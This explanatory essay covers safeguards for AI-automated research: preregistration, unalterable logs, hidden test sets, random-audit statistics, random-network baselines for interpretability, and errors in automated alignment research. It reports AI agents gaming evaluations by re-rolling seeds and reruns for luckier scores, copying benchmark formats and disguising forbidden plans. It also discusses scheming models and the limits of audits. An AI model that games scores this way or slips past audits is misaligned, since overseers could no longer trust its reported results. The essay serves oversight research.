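An overseer should require the system to register its hypothesis, main measure and analysis before it has access to the data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner automated this step in a 2026 experiment, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their AI agents looked for ways to train small language models out of faults such as deception and flattery. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and the reasons for it. The software locked this text and later published it with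 the result, so the agent could not adapt its reasons to the outcome. A second AI model rejected any method whose code did not match the text.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public register of AI-generated hypotheses, which systems would fill in automatically before any simulation or laboratory test. A system could still try 1,000 hypotheses and write up only one, but readers could see the other 999 and correct for how many were tried.

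The overseer also needs a record of every attempt, including crashed runs, discarded datasets and repeated experiments. The system should not be able to alter this record. In another 2026 experiment with AI agents, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues kept the important logs outside the agents' workspace so that the agents could not delete them by accident.

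The final test data should be out of the system's reach too. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the operating system blocked access to it and a separate program did the scoring. Even when the answers are hidden, a system can inflate its score if it can submit predictions repeatedly. Wen and colleagues removed the answers but let their agents submit as often as they liked. Some agents repeatedly tried new random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and kept those that happened to score well. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

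Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a system submits 100 sets of random guesses. The best set will typically score about 54% by chance. Once a dataset's scores have been used to improve or choose methods, it can no longer serve as the final test. Chen and colleagues therefore used three sets of tests. The agents tried to improve their scores on the first, the researchers used the second to choose among the leading methods, and the third played no part in any choice.

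Someone independent should then replicate a random sample of the links the system accepted and of those it rejected, preferably on new data. Suppose a system accepts 50 links and rejects 950, and a laboratory tests 20 of each. If 12 of the accepted links hold up, the share for all 50 is probably between about 39% and 78%. If one of the rejected links holds up, the best estimate is that the system missed about 48 true links, but the plausible range runs from about 8 to more than 220. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would also produce about one success in 20 even if every rejected link were false. A sample of this size can reveal that a large share of the rejected links are true, but when the share is small, it can't show how many true links the system missed.

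Finally, the overseer should publish these error rates with the findings, along with the number of attempts and the size of each sample. A reader learns much more from "12 of 20 randomly chosen links held up" than from "independently validated".

### What a random audit can detect

Replication is expensive, so an overseer may be able to check only the logs and code of most runs, and only for a random sample. If a share *q* of runs is flawed and the auditor examines *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one flawed run is:

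1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

The formula assumes that the auditor always recognizes a flaw and that the sample is a small part of the total.

| Share of runs with a flaw | Audit of 20 runs | Audit of 60 runs | Audit of 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 2.4% | 38% | 77% | over 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | over 99% |
| 10% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |

Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to scan the records of all 1,601 methods their agents had tried, and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these cases, the agent had re-run the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others copied the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. A random audit of 20 methods would probably have found no cheating. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor could have missed some cases.

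If an audit of *n* runs finds no flaws, the share of flawed runs could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, or 5% for an audit of 60 runs. This limit hardly depends on the total number of runs, so it is about the same for 200,000 runs as for 2,000, but 5% of 200,000 is 10,000 flawed runs.

Imperfect auditors create more work for people. Suppose 3 of the 60 runs are flawed and the auditor has the error rates that Luo and colleagues measured for auditors given logs and code. It would flag about two of the three flawed runs and 17 of the 57 sound ones, and a person would have to check each flagged run.

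A random audit is also unlikely to find a rare but serious flaw. If just one of 1,601 runs contained an invented result, an audit of 60 would have about a 4% chance of including it. An invented result may also look better than the real ones, so it could easily be the one the system reports. The overseer should therefore check every result that people will act on, and use the random sample to estimate the error rate among the rest. They should choose the sample only after the runs have finished, so the system can't treat those runs differently. If all the runs share the same scoring code, the auditor should also recalculate some scores with different code, because a single bug could otherwise affect every run without anyone noticing.

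### More laboratories or different agents

These rules require tests, and laboratories already have more hypotheses than they can test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026) argues that the gap between proposing and testing ideas is widening in most disciplines. It urges governments to fund existing public laboratories and open them to researchers with computer-generated hypotheses, for example by renting out bench space. It also recommends shared automated laboratories, because few institutions could afford their own. Google DeepMind accepts that automation suits only some fields and can't make cells grow faster. The company develops the agents that produce these hypotheses, so it has an interest in other people paying to test them. However, the survey of scientists with growing backlogs supports its claim that the gap is widening.

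How much the extra capacity helps depends on how laboratories use it. Suppose they test 1,000 links, of which 5% are true, with a test that detects 80% of true links and gives a false positive for 5% of spurious ones. About 40 true links and 48 spurious ones will pass, so only about 46% of the links that pass are true. Repeating the test independently on those 88 links would leave about 32 true ones and two spurious ones, raising the share of true links to 93%. Testing 88 new links instead would add a few more true ones but leave the share at about 46%. Repeating the test would not, however, remove spurious links that come from a shared cause.

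Bisht and colleagues argued in May 2026 that larger models and better tools won't be enough for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences. They exclude mathematics, where proofs are quick to check. They think scientists who use AI drift towards problems that are easy to measure. Models learn from published papers, which leave out failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge needed in the laboratory. Training on human preferences pushes the models towards familiar ideas, and most benchmarks reward single predictions instead of long investigations.

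Their own experiment supports the point about familiar ideas. They asked 12 leading models for hypotheses that would extend 102 papers in materials science and biology. Ten hypotheses from one model contained the equivalent of about 2.9 distinct ideas in materials science and 2.6 in biology. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised these figures only to 3.6 and 3.1. An overseer who asks several models for alternatives will therefore get less variety than the number of models suggests.

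They also cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and changed their beliefs after a refutation in only 26%. Anthropic's enzyme search is a partial counterexample because an agent followed up an unexpected pattern, but people still reviewed the reports and ran the laboratory tests. This fits Bisht and colleagues' view that AI works best as a "co-scientist".

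The two proposals would work well together. If new laboratories had to publish their failed tests in a register, they would supply some of the knowledge missing from journals. Bisht and colleagues mention a 2016 study in which a model trained partly on unpublished failures chose conditions for making new crystals more successfully than experienced chemists did.

### An explanation that also fits a random network

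Researchers testing a drug can eventually find out whether it works, but AI safety researchers often can't observe the outcome they care about, because they can't safely give a model the chance to cause a disaster. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as what happens inside the model.

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often use a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. They hope that each item, or feature, corresponds to a concept the model has learned, such as legal terminology. Another language model labels a feature by reading passages where the feature is active and writing an explanation. A model then uses this explanation to predict where else the feature is active, and the explanation scores higher when the predictions are more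 accurate.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on networks that had learned nothing. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and replaced the parameters with random ones of similar size. They then trained new autoencoders on the activations and scored 100 features from each. In the larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained networks. Scores fell almost to chance in a control where each word had a different random representation every time it appeared, so the scoring method could detect nonsense.

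Heap and colleagues suggest that the readable features may come from the text. A rare word such as "serendipitous" gives the network the same distinctive input every time. Random parameters scramble this input but can leave it distinctive enough for an autoencoder to find. An explanation such as "active on the word *serendipitous*" would then be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the network had learned the concept. The random breast cancer signatures, which did predict survival, had a similar problem.

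The scores didn't capture one difference between the trained and random networks. Features in the trained networks' later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while those in the random networks responded to only one or a few. The scores also distinguished trained from random networks better when the models were small. Some features may therefore still be meaningful, but a high average score is weak evidence of learned concepts unless researchers compare it with the score for a random network.

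*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. The researchers first made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth found 43%. On a real language model, the researchers then compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted versions, whose important parts had to stay at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and did equally well when researchers used the features to edit the model's behaviour. They were not completely random, because their other parts could still learn.

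An AI research system with the goal of finding readable features in a network could produce thousands of them, all with high scores and correct code, and write a convincing but wrong paper about what the network had learned. Keeping a record of every attempt and holding back test data would not expose the error, because the scores would be just as high on new text. The overseer would have to know to ask for a comparison with a random network.

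### Which safety research people can evaluate

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith considers how people could evaluate AI systems' work on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as its developers intend. People can evaluate the research itself, or they can evaluate the process that produced it, as a reader might trust a physics textbook because of who wrote it. For AI, evaluating the process could mean testing a system on problems people can check and studying how well its performance carries over to harder ones.

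Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that improves a clear measure, and fairly optimistic about research that experiments can test. Conceptual work, such as identifying new threats or judging an overall safety strategy, is harder because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, and they often still disagree. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve methods for evaluating the rest. For example, researchers could withhold recent results in a specialist field from a model, then see whether non-specialists can use the model to reach the right answers. The autoencoder research is a reason for caution even about the easier kinds. It had clear measures and plenty of experiments, but the measures did not establish what researchers wanted to know.

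The 2026 experiments had similar successes and problems. Wen and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a problem similar to people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. On data about which chatbot answers people prefer, the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers, while two of the researchers had closed 23% after spending seven days adjusting earlier methods. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger model with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. On mathematics problems, agents also found that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak model's judgements.

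The best methods in the experiment by Chen and colleagues reduced all ten faults on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. They also beat experienced researchers' proposals on all seven faults for which the researchers had made them, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Each winning method was the best of about 150, which inflates its original score. If all 150 were equally good, the winner's score would typically be too high by about 2.6 times the random error in a single score.

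The experiment also checked whether the training had damaged the models' other abilities. All ten winning methods passed, yet the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, which could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. If the training had no effect on this ability, ten drops out of ten would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 experiments. Some of the cases shared a starting model, so the true probability is higher, but the pattern suggests that the training made the models worse at following instructions.

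In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that errors in combining evidence could produce a dangerously wrong safety assessment even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

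Suppose we estimated the chance of scheming at 10% before the papers, and that together they lower the estimate to 0.1% if their shared theory is right. If there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are therefore worthless, the overall chance of scheming is about 2%. That is about 20 times the 0.1% that a reader who trusted the theory would estimate.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than those in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the others, and AI systems may make kinds of mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such errors, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

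A proposed test would measure in advance how often reviewers miss errors. One team would instruct an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would look for them with the help of other agents. The share of errors the second team missed would be a false acceptance rate for safety research, at least for errors like the hidden ones.
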